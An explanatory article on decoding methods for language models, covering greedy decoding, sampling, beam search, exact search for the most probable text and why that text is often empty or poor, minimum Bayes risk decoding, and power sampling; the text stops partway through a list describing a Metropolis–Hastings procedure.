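# Why language models are not searched as trees: greedy decoding, beam search and planning over token choices

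## What tree does a language model define, and how do greedy decoding and beam search move through it?

A language model is a program, in current systems a large neural network, that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a small unit of text). Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to write their answers one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a separate procedure called decoding picks one, and the program appends it to the text. This repeats until the procedure picks a special end marker.

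Any token can follow any other, so the possible outputs form a tree. The root is the user's prompt, each branch adds one token, and each path from the root to an end marker is one complete text. Chess programs have always searched trees of this kind, looking many moves ahead before committing to one. Text generation systems rarely do this. Most follow a single path down the tree and never go back, while some keep a handful of paths at once.

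### Next-token probabilities and the chain rule

A token is a word or part of a word, and a model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary size between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the network condenses the text so far into a list of some thousands of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's score, or logit, which can be any real number.

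A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(v) is the score of token v, its probability is

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, for instance, get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No token ever gets a probability of exactly zero, so every branch of the tree stays open, however absurd the text to which it leads.

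At each step, the network outputs this whole list of probabilities. Aboulalaâ advises against the common description of a language model as a predictor of "the next best word", because the model doesn't output a best word. A word is selected from the list in a separate step, and decoding methods differ in how they do this.

The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule of probability. The chance of a complete output is the chance of its first token given the prompt, times the chance of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end marker. Programs usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

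log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 given token 1) + … ,

with every term also conditional on the prompt. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, illustrate this with the output "cats are playful." The program adds the log-probability of "cats", of "are" after "cats", of "playful" after "cats are", and of the full stop after all three words. Each term is negative, since each probability is below 1. A text's total therefore falls with every token it gains, and a long text starts at a disadvantage against a short one.

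### How large the tree is

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, calculate the size of the search space for a machine translation system with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰, possible outputs of 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. A chatbot's answer often runs to hundreds of tokens.

A program computes the tree's branches as it needs them instead of storing the whole tree. Running the network once on a node's partial text gives the probabilities of all its next tokens, so a decoding method has to choose which nodes to run the network on. Xiao and Zhu describe the common scheme as a loop that extends every remaining partial text by every token in the vocabulary, then prunes the results to a manageable number. Under this scheme, greedy decoding, sampling and beam search are three rules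 for pruning.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and discards the rest. It runs the network once per token and, for a given model and prompt, always produces the same text. *Beam Search*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares greedy decoding with exhaustive search for a vocabulary of 10,000 and an output of ten tokens. Exhaustive search would have to evaluate 10⁴⁰ sequences, while greedy decoding evaluates 10⁵ probabilities.

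Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it can miss a very probable continuation that follows the second most probable one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this the method's main drawback in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, but note that greedy decoding is still widely used.

Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. Although sampling draws one token at a time, by the chain rule it produces each complete text with exactly the probability that text has in the whole tree, so a text with probability 0.01 appears on average in one run out of a hundred.

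Pure sampling also has a weakness, because tens of thousands of tokens have tiny probabilities that add up. Suppose the implausible tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, which Aboulalaâ considers typical. The chance of drawing none of them in 500 tokens is then 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million. Once drawn, a bad token becomes part of the text on which all later probabilities depend. Two adjustments to sampling are common.

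The program divides every score by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between tokens, and one above 1 narrows them. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, but at any temperature above zero, implausible tokens can still be chosen.

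Top-p sampling removes them. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it under the name nucleus sampling. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p (0.9, say), rescales those to sum to 1, and draws from them. Top-k sampling, an older related method, keeps a fixed number of tokens, which can be too many at some positions and too few at others. Top-p sampling keeps few tokens after "The capital of France is", where nearly all the probability is on one token, and many after "The story begins with", where hundreds of tokens are reasonable.

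### Beam search

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. Their number, k, is the beam width. Stahlberg and Byrne set out the procedure as follows:

1. Run the network on the prompt and keep the k most probable first tokens.
2. Run the network on each of the k partial texts. With a vocabulary of size V, this yields k × V candidate extensions. A candidate's score is the log-probability of the text it extends plus that of its new token.
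3. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores, whichever partial text they extend, and discard the rest for good. A candidate that already ends in the end marker stays in the running without further extension.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the best-scoring text in the beam is complete, and return it.

Many implementations also correct for the disadvantage of long texts by dividing a text's log-probability by its length raised to some power. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 1 for the exponent. Stahlberg and Byrne regard this correction as a practical fix without a justification in probability theory.

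With k set to 1, beam search is greedy decoding. A beam of width k takes k times as much computation as greedy decoding, since the network processes k partial texts at each step. In Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiments, a beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10. Xiao and Zhu consider a width of 2 to 5 usually sufficient, because wider beams bring diminishing gains.

A small example shows where the methods differ. Suppose every text has two tokens, and the first is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4.

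| First token | Second token | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | C (0.4) | 0.24 |
| A (0.6) | D (0.3) | 0.18 |
| A (0.6) | E (0.3) | 0.18 |
| B (0.4) | C (0.9) | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | D (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding chooses A, which has probability 0.6 against 0.4 for B, then C, producing a text with probability 0.24. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both A and B, scores all five extensions, and finds B-C, which has probability 0.36. In logarithms, B-C scores −1.02 and A-C scores −1.43. Greedy decoding chose the most probable token at each step but missed the more probable text. Dive into Deep Learning gives a longer example in which the better path departs from the greedy one at the second token, taking a token with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4, but has a higher overall probability, 0.054 against 0.048.

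Sampling from the same tree returns B-C, the most probable text, 36 per cent of the time and A-C 24 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of A at the first step rises from 0.6 to 0.69, and A-C becomes more likely than B-C, at 33 per cent against 30. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it moves the output towards the greedy path, even when another path is more probable overall.

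Beam search succeeds here because the tree has only two first tokens and the beam keeps both. Suppose the tree instead has three first tokens, with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and their best continuations have probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.98. The best complete texts then have probabilities 0.16, 0.175 and 0.245. A beam of 2 drops the third token at the first step and returns the text with probability 0.175. A beam of 3 would find the best text, but it can fail in the same way on a tree with four first tokens. Beam search ranks partial texts by their probability so far, so it can drop the start of the most probable text, and it never returns to a path it has dropped.

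Beam search often misses the most probable text with real models. Even with a beam of 100, Stahlberg and Byrne's system missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences. These misses may not make the output worse, because the most probable text is often poor.

### What a chess program has and a language model lacks

Game programs search much larger parts of their trees than a beam does, and this works very well. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero could play this well while examining so few because it had good information about which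 positions mattered.

That information came from a neural network with two outputs, which *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) calls the "policy head" and the "value head". A policy is a rule that proposes moves; AlphaZero's gives each possible move a probability. A value function estimates the average outcome of an unfinished game. Both depend on the reward, which is the score of a finished game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rules of chess fix the reward, and AlphaZero's training adjusted the value estimates to match it. The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, plays out many lines from the current position, favouring moves that combine a high probability, a high value and few earlier visits.

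A language model's next-token probabilities are a policy, like AlphaZero's move probabilities, but nothing in its output corresponds to the reward or the value function. Aboulalaâ points out that a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct, because the standard training objective measures the match with the training text and has no term that refers to the world. Further training can make good answers more probable, but the model still outputs only next-token probabilities at each step.

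Beam search in effect uses a text's accumulated log-probability as a stand-in for its value, but a more probable text can have a lower value. Suppose that the five texts in the table are answers to an arithmetic question and that only A-D is correct, so the reward is 1 for A-D and 0 for the other four. If the program continues by sampling, the value of having written A is 0.3, the chance that D comes next, and the value of having written B is 0. A program with a value function would therefore drop B after one token. Beam search with a width of 2 returns B-C, which is wrong, and widening the beam does not help because B-C is the most probable text in the tree.

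Searching a token tree the way AlphaZero searches a game therefore requires someone to supply a reward and a value function. The reward is easier to supply for some tasks, where a program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run code against tests. There is no fixed rule for scoring an essay or a piece of advice. The value function is harder to supply for every task, because it has to judge a text that may be only a few words long and could continue in almost any direction.

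Two popular methods avoid the problem by comparing only finished texts. Best-of-N samples N complete outputs independently and keeps the one that a scorer, often a separately trained model, ranks highest. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples several complete solutions and returns the most common final answer. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of such methods to their simplicity and ease of scaling. Both methods follow several paths from the root to an end marker, without using the results of one path to choose the next.

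For an ordinary chat reply, the usual default is to sample a single path. Xiao and Zhu write that sampling has become more common than beam search for open-ended text, and Aboulalaâ describes beam search as largely abandoned in conversational systems as of 2026, with top-p sampling the default. The companies' documentation is consistent with this. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* gives a default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause looping or worse results. AWS's *Request and Response*, a page for developers using Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud, also lists a default of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

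Several newer models no longer let users change these settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, reports the same of Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check which form of sampling such a model uses.

A chat model typically follows one random path down an enormous tree, although far more thorough ways to search a tree have existed for decades and have made chess programs superhuman. There are four possible reasons why these methods have not become the standard way to produce text. They may optimize for the wrong thing, lack a reliable way to guide the search, require too much computation, or have become less necessary as models improved.

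## Would the most probable text be the best text?

Beam search looks for the text with the highest total probability, called the mode, and often misses it. If the mode were also the best text, a more thorough search would produce better writing. Researchers have tested this with methods that find more probable texts than beam search, including one that always finds the mode.

### How to search for more probable texts

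Exact search seems hopeless in a tree with 10⁹⁰ possible outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne made it feasible for translation by using the fact that a text's probability falls with every token it gains. Suppose a program already has a complete text with probability 0.2, and some partial text has fallen to 0.19. No continuation of that partial text can win, so the program can skip the whole branch below it. The method works as follows:

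1. Run ordinary beam search and record the log-probability of its output as the score to beat.
2. Go down the tree depth first, which means following one branch as far as it leads before trying the next. At each node, try the end marker before any other token, so that complete texts turn up early.
3. Turn back whenever a partial text scores below the score to beat.
4. Whenever a complete text scores higher, make its score the new score to beat.
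5. When no branches are left, return the best complete text.

In the earlier example with three first tokens, exact search would start with the probability of the beam's result, 0.175, as the score to beat. The third token, which the beam dropped, has a higher probability, 0.25, so exact search would follow it and find the most probable text, at 0.245.

Exact search is practical only when some complete text is fairly probable, because it saves work by skipping partial texts that are less probable than the best complete text found so far. The probabilities of partial texts of the same length add up to at most 1, so at most 2,000 of them can have a probability of 0.0005 or higher. If the best complete text has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰, the limit is 10³⁰, and skipping branches hardly helps.

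Best-first search is an alternative that takes less computation. It keeps the partial texts it has found in a queue and always extends the one with the highest score, whatever its length, so it can return to a path set aside many steps earlier. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Best-k Search Algorithm for Neural Text Generation*, found that it took about ten times as long as beam search under similar conditions, because it extended one text at a time, while graphics chips are efficient only when they process many at once. It also often reached its computation limit before finishing any text. Each added token lowers a text's probability, so the search keeps returning to shorter partial texts.

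Best-k search extends the k best texts in the queue together and subtracts from each text's score a penalty that grows the longer the text has waited there. On one question-writing task, it produced 20 different questions per input, against 10 for beam search, and the questions shared slightly more words with human-written ones (an overlap score of 27.0 against 25.9). But this version ranked texts by average log-probability per token instead of total log-probability, so it was no longer searching for the most probable text.

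Grosse, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees*, kept total probability as the goal and tried to reach it with fewer runs of the network. Their method, ULTS, estimates something that beam search ignores, namely how much more probability a partial text will lose before it ends. The highest probability that any complete text below a node can have is

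v = c × Δ,

where c is the known probability of the text so far and Δ is the unknown probability of its best continuation. Before the search, the program measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities usually are. It then works out a range of plausible values of Δ for each depth, starting from the last token and moving back towards the root. If the model usually puts nearly all its probability on one token, a path that has fallen behind has little chance of catching up. With flatter probabilities it has a better chance, and the program should explore more.

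During the search, the program draws many random values of Δ for each branch and follows the branch that most often has the best value. It extends the partial text it reaches, updates the estimates along the path back to the root, and starts again. It can stop once the estimated chance that a better text remains falls below a threshold, which Grosse and colleagues set at 10 per cent.

ULTS finds more probable texts than beam search while extending fewer partial texts. On a summarization task with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it extended 138 partial texts on average and reached an average log-probability of −18.3. Beam search with a width of 5 extended 196 and reached −21.3. The difference of 3 means the ULTS summaries were typically about 20 times as probable.

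More probable texts were not always better. In a translation test, Grosse and colleagues also measured BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. BLEU was highest at a width of about 3 and fell at larger widths, even though the log-probability kept rising.

### What exact search found

Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to translate 2,169 English sentences from a standard set of news texts into German. The translation model was a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

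| Method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. In total, the outputs of exact search were only 6 per cent as long as the human translations.

Stahlberg and Byrne distinguish search errors, where the search fails to find the most probable text, from model errors, where the most probable text is bad. Beam search made a search error on 57.7 per cent of the sentences, and these errors often kept it from choosing the empty translation. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such translation models need "just the right amount of beam search errors", and call this highly unsatisfactory.

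Several networks had this problem. Two models with older designs had an empty mode for 47.7 and 41.2 per cent of the sentences. A larger transformer did better, but its mode was still empty for 25.8 per cent. The mode was empty most often for long sentences, including nearly all those above 40 tokens.

Forbidding very short outputs didn't solve this. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source sentence, many outputs were only slightly longer than that. They also ran exact search with the output length fixed, but on only about half of the test set because a single sentence could take over a day. When the length was set to that of beam search's output, exact search got the same BLEU score as beam search, 37.0. When it was set to that of the human translation, exact search got 37.9, but a real system doesn't know that length in advance.

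The usual correction is to divide the log-probability by the text's length. On the same sentences, this raised the score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still below the 37.0 of plain beam search, which used less computation and made many search errors.

### Why the most probable text is often poor

Simple arithmetic explains the empty translations. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.0005 to ending the text immediately, and a good translation has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. The whole translation has a probability of 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.00013, so the empty text is almost four times as probable. At 0.8 per token, the empty text is more probable than any translation of 35 tokens or more.

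The empty text would still appear in only one of every 2,000 samples. Nearly all the probability belongs to translations with words in them, but it may be divided among many acceptable translations, whereas there is only one empty text. If a million good translations shared 99 per cent of the probability equally, each would have about one chance in a million, and the empty text would be about 500 times as probable as any one of them.

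Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how widely real translation models spread their probability. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. The distinct translations in each set of 1,000 together held, on average, between 16.4 and 57.8 per cent of the probability, depending on the language pair. They held much less when the sentences came from a different kind of text than the training data.

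The samples were also close to the human translations in length and word choice, while beam search usually produced shorter texts. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the models describe translations fairly well as a whole, and that much of the problem comes from using the mode to represent a model's distribution. They don't recommend returning a single random sample either, since it can be bad.

Eikema and Aziz note, referring to typicality in information theory, that the most probable outcome can be unrepresentative even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable still, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences, and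 the number of heads will be between 50 and 70 about 97 per cent of the time. In the same way, ordinary writing contains some words that a reader wouldn't have guessed, and a text made up only of the most expected words is very unusual.

In longer texts, a search for high probability also tends to end in a loop, repeating the same phrase over and over. Holtzman and colleagues showed this for GPT-2 with beam search. A phrase that has already appeared three times in a row is likely to appear a fourth time, and language models learn this pattern. Each repetition makes the next one more probable, until adding more tokens barely lowers the probability of the whole text.

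A deeper search is more likely to choose the tokens that lead into a loop, because the loop's advantage in probability over ordinary text grows with length. Suppose that getting into a loop takes a few odd tokens with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and that every token after that has a probability of 0.99. After 200 more tokens, the total probability is about 10⁻¹¹. An ordinary text of 200 tokens with an average probability of 0.5 has a total of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Dividing the log-probability by length doesn't help, because the loop's average probability per token gets closer to 0.99 the longer it runs.

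Grosse and colleagues compared methods on a diversity score, which is lower for more repetitive text. Top-p sampling scored 0.82, and beam search scored 0.33. ULTS also scored 0.33, despite its more efficient search. Its score rose to 0.55 when they added a repetition penalty to its objective.

### The argument for keeping the mode

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis, accepts that the mode is a poor summary of what a model has learned, but asks why modes are bad and whether searching for probable texts can still be useful. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, had given an answer to both questions. (MAP, short for "maximum a posteriori", is the technical name for looking for the mode.)

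They argue that a small amount of noise in the training data can make a bad output the most probable one, even under a perfect model. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, but with probability ε the training data contains one of 10 equally likely bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a good translation is the most probable output as long as ε is below 1/3. If the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely good abstracts and the same 10 bad outputs, a bad output becomes the most probable once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Sampling would almost never produce a bad output at that noise level, but exact search would always return one.

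Other kinds of noise harm sampling but not the mode. If every word of a 100-word story has a 10 per cent chance of a spelling mistake, a sampled story contains ten mistakes on average. The most probable story contains none, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any one misspelling. Low temperatures and top-p sampling deal with such noise, but Yoshida and colleagues saw no comparable protection for methods that look for the mode.

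They extended exact search to larger models and counted how often the most probable text was empty. LLaMA-7B is a 2023 language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it trained further to answer requests.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation model | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 with further training on short stories | 28.7% |
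| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | 16% |
| Guanaco | 7.7% |

The further training made empty modes much rarer, probably because its examples always contained full answers, but other bad modes remained. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the user's prompt, and for 46 of 1,000 prompts Alpaca's was a placeholder for "no output". LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly came from factual questions with a single answer, while open-ended requests tended to have empty modes. This fits the explanation that when there are many good texts, they share the probability, so each can be less probable than a bad one. It may also explain why beam search is still used for tasks such as translation, where the input limits the range of good outputs.

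Yoshida and colleagues propose searching for the most probable text that meets some condition, the simplest being a fixed length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a log-probability of −7.9. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," had a log-probability of −9.6. Once the required length was long enough for a full sentence, nearly all of the most probable texts were fluent and relevant, both for translation and for stories. However, exact search at a fixed length takes so much computation that they stopped at 12 tokens, which is too short to tell whether loops or dull writing would appear in longer texts.

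For longer outputs they used an approximate method. A small trained classifier estimates the chance that the finished text will meet the condition, and at every step beam search adds the logarithm of that estimate to each partial text's log-probability. In a test with LLaMA-7B, the condition was that a separate model for judging answers would rate the output as good. Human raters preferred the outputs of the guided search in 55 per cent of cases and those of ordinary beam search in 30.5 per cent, with ties in the rest.

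This is a real improvement, but it only weakly supports searching by probability. The classifier predicts the quality of a finished text from an unfinished one, as a value function does, and its standard of quality came from a model trained to judge answers. The experiment also compared guided beam search with plain beam search, not with sampling, which most systems use.

### Choosing the most representative text

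Minimum Bayes risk decoding drops the search for the mode altogether. The program samples N complete texts and returns the one that is most similar, on average, to the rest. In symbols, it picks the text y with the highest value of

(1/N) Σ u(y, y′),

where the sum runs over the sampled texts y′ and u is a measure of similarity.

Suppose a model produces four translations: "The meeting starts at noon", "The meeting begins at noon", "The meeting starts at midday" and an empty text. Let the similarity of two texts be the share of word positions at which they match. The first translation matches the second and the third at four of five positions and the empty text at none, so its average similarity to the other three is 0.53. The second and third each average 0.47, and the empty text averages 0. The program returns the first translation because it has the highest average, even if the empty text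 is the most probable of the four.

Majority voting is a special case of this method. If two solutions count as fully similar when their final answers match and completely different otherwise, the method returns a solution with the most common answer.

Eikema and Aziz found that an approximate version of minimum Bayes risk decoding gave competitive translations, especially where the model was uncertain, and later research has favoured this approach. According to *When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026), this and similar methods produce translations closer to human preferences than greedy decoding or beam search does. The disadvantage is that the program has to generate all the candidates and compare each one with every other, so 1,024 candidates require about a million comparisons.

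Garcia Gilabert and colleagues generated that many candidates for each of 960 English sentences, translating into Spanish, Russian and German with four models. With one of the models, about 60 per cent of the sentences had reached at least 95 per cent of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while the other sentences kept improving. The gain was usually larger where the model spread probability more evenly over next tokens (the rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model). In these cases no single translation stands out, and the most probable one is least informative about the rest. They used the same automatic metric to choose and grade the translations, so a human reader may not notice part of the measured gain.

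### Wider beams on recent models

Much of this evidence comes from translation and from small, older models. Mathematics could be different because a problem usually has one correct answer, although there are many ways to write the solution.

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. Six were reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. The questions came from three editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wider beams either made no difference or reduced accuracy. With DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the width exceeded 2.

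Agarwal and colleagues also compared beam search at a width of 8 with majority voting over eight samples. They report beam results for seven of the models on four tests, which gives 28 comparisons. Majority voting scored higher in 24 of them and beam search in two. On AIME 2024, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 73.3 per cent with beam search and 80 per cent with voting, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 33.3 per cent and 83.3 per cent. The two methods used similar numbers of tokens with both models. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of a few points on a test that small means little, but voting's advantage across all the comparisons is clear.

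The kind of beam search that produced these results is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues used the models through an outside company's API and limited themselves to methods that work this way. They describe beam search only as keeping partial texts with high probability, and don't explain how they obtained the probabilities, whether they corrected for length, or how much text they added at each step. They also list sampling settings (temperature and top-p) for each model, although standard beam search involves no random sampling. The experiment is good evidence that one implementation of beam search did poorly on recent models, but it doesn't establish that the models' most probable solutions are wrong.

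In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam search on three 7-billion-parameter models. Ranking beams by the model's own probabilities gave no benefit at any width, but wider beams helped when a trained scorer ranked them.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under one condition, the number of samples that beam search guided by probability needs grows polynomially with the length of the answer, while the known guarantees for best-of-N can require exponentially many. The condition is that, for every length t, the first t tokens of the correct answer must be at least e^(κt) times as probable as any other t tokens, where κ is a fixed positive number. If κ is 0.1, the first 100 tokens of the correct answer must be at least 22,000 times as probable as any alternative. The paper also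 constructs a case without this condition where a beam of width 1 loses the best answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

The condition applies even to two beginnings that differ only in their last token, so the correct next token must always be the most probable one. Beam search is still useful in this setting because the program doesn't have access to the model's probabilities and has to estimate them from samples. A program with access to them would find the correct answer by greedy decoding.

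## Do next-token probabilities already take the future into account?

Greedy decoding and sampling do not look ahead as a chess program does, but the next-token probabilities they use already account for every possible continuation. Whether this makes search unnecessary depends on how the probabilities combine those continuations and how well a real network computes them.

### A token's probability is a sum over its futures

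In the earlier example with five texts, the model gave A a probability of 0.6, which is the sum of the probabilities of the three texts that begin with A (0.24, 0.18 and 0.18). The two texts that begin with B have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04, which add up to 0.4. In any token tree, a token's probability at the root is the total probability of all the complete texts that begin with it. Further down, it is the total for the texts that continue with that token, divided by the total for all texts that continue from the current node.

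A search for the most probable text compares the single most probable text that follows each token. That text has probability 0.36 after B and only 0.24 after A, so the search chooses B. Greedy decoding also takes the future into account, but it compares the total probability of all the texts that follow each token. It chooses A because the three texts after A have a higher total, even though each is less probable than the best text after B.

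The sum adds up for any model, even a badly trained one, because a text's probability is defined as the product of its next-token probabilities. The sum matters when something outside the model, such as the way people write or a reward, determines how probable each whole text should be. To match those whole-text probabilities, the model has to get every next-token probability right, including those that depend on words much later in the text. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right probability of "an" depends on how likely "accountant" is to follow.

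### From whole-text scores to next-token scores

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out exactly what a next-token score has to contain. They start from an energy-based model, which gives each complete text a score R and applies a single softmax to all of them:

P(text) = exp(R(text)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible text. Such a model judges texts as wholes, but nobody can compute Z for a tree of realistic size. An ordinary language model avoids this problem by applying a softmax at each token.

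To convert one into the other, suppose that R is the sum of a score r for each token. If only finished texts have a score, the last token carries all of it and the others get zero. For texts of two tokens, a and then b, the probability of a is the sum over everything that can follow it:

P(a) = Σ exp(r(a) + r(b after a)) / Z = exp(r(a)) × Σ exp(r(b after a)) / Z,

where both sums run over b. Writing V(a) for the logarithm of the last sum gives

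P(a) = exp(r(a) + V(a)) / Z.

This is a softmax over first tokens, in which each token's score is r(a) + V(a). For longer texts, the same step applies repeatedly from the last token back to the first. If s is the text so far and s + a is that text with token a added, the general rule is

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s + a), with V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, b)).

Here q is the score the network has to output for the next token. For the end marker, q equals r because nothing follows it. V is a value function that condenses every possible continuation into one number. It does this using log-sum-exp, which acts like a softened maximum. Two continuations with scores 2 and 0 give 2.13, barely more than the better one alone, while two with scores of 2 give 2.69.

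The rule is a special case of a known equation in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward. The Bellman equation sets the value of a move equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best move available afterwards. The soft Bellman equation replaces that maximum with a log-sum-exp, which suits a program that also earns reward for keeping its choices random. In most problems, solving it takes many rounds of approximation because the same situation can recur. A text only grows, so a program could solve it in a single pass back from the leaves of the token tree. But the number of leaves grows exponentially with the text's length, so this is possible only for tiny trees.

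Training can get around this. When developers train a language model by reward, they usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible solution gives each text a probability proportional to

P_original(text) × exp(R(text)),

where R is the reward in units of the penalty's weight. Suppose again that the five texts answer an arithmetic question and only A-D is correct, and give A-D a reward of 2.3, which multiplies its weight by ten. Its weight rises from 0.18 to 1.8, and the five weights now add up to 2.62. The probability of A goes up from 0.6 to 0.85, and that of D after A from 0.3 to 0.81. Greedy decoding now returns the correct answer.

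The reward arrived only after the second token, but it also changed the probability of the first. The ideal solution is an energy-based model, and reward training adjusts an ordinary model to imitate it. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe this training as distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. The training builds into the network's weights the lookahead that a search would repeat for every prompt.

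The equivalence holds for ideal functions, which can take any value at every node of the tree. A trained network only approximates them, and it has to estimate V without seeing any continuation. Blondel and colleagues prove that the gap between the ideal distribution and the network's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average difference in log-probability) is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score, where T is the maximum length. For 1,000 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the limit is 20. A gap that large would make a typical text hundreds of millions of times less probable than it should be. This is a worst case, but it means the theorem guarantees little for long texts. The experiments that confirm the theory used tiny models with small vocabularies and short texts, for which a computer can calculate Z exactly.

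### Sharpening whole texts

Lowering the temperature makes probable tokens more probable, one position at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead raises the probability of each whole text to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the power distribution. An α of 1 leaves the model unchanged, while sampling with a very large α almost always returns the most probable text.

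With α = 4, the difference shows up at the first token of the example:

| First token | Fourth powers of its texts, added up | Share | Fourth power of the token's own probability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24⁴ + 0.18⁴ + 0.18⁴ = 0.0054 | 24% | 0.6⁴ = 0.130 | 84% |
| B | 0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴ = 0.0168 | 76% | 0.4⁴ = 0.026 | 16% |

Sharpening whole texts favours B, which leads to the single most probable text. Sharpening token by token, as a temperature of 0.25 does, favours A even more strongly than the unsharpened probabilities do. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the two differ by one factor per token. Here, multiplying each token's low-temperature weight by the sum of the fourth powers of its continuations' probabilities gives the power distribution. The factor is 0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.042 for A and 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 0.656 for B. It is larger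 for tokens after which the model is fairly sure how to go on.

Computing the factor exactly would again mean visiting the whole tree. Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose total is unknown:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything after it.
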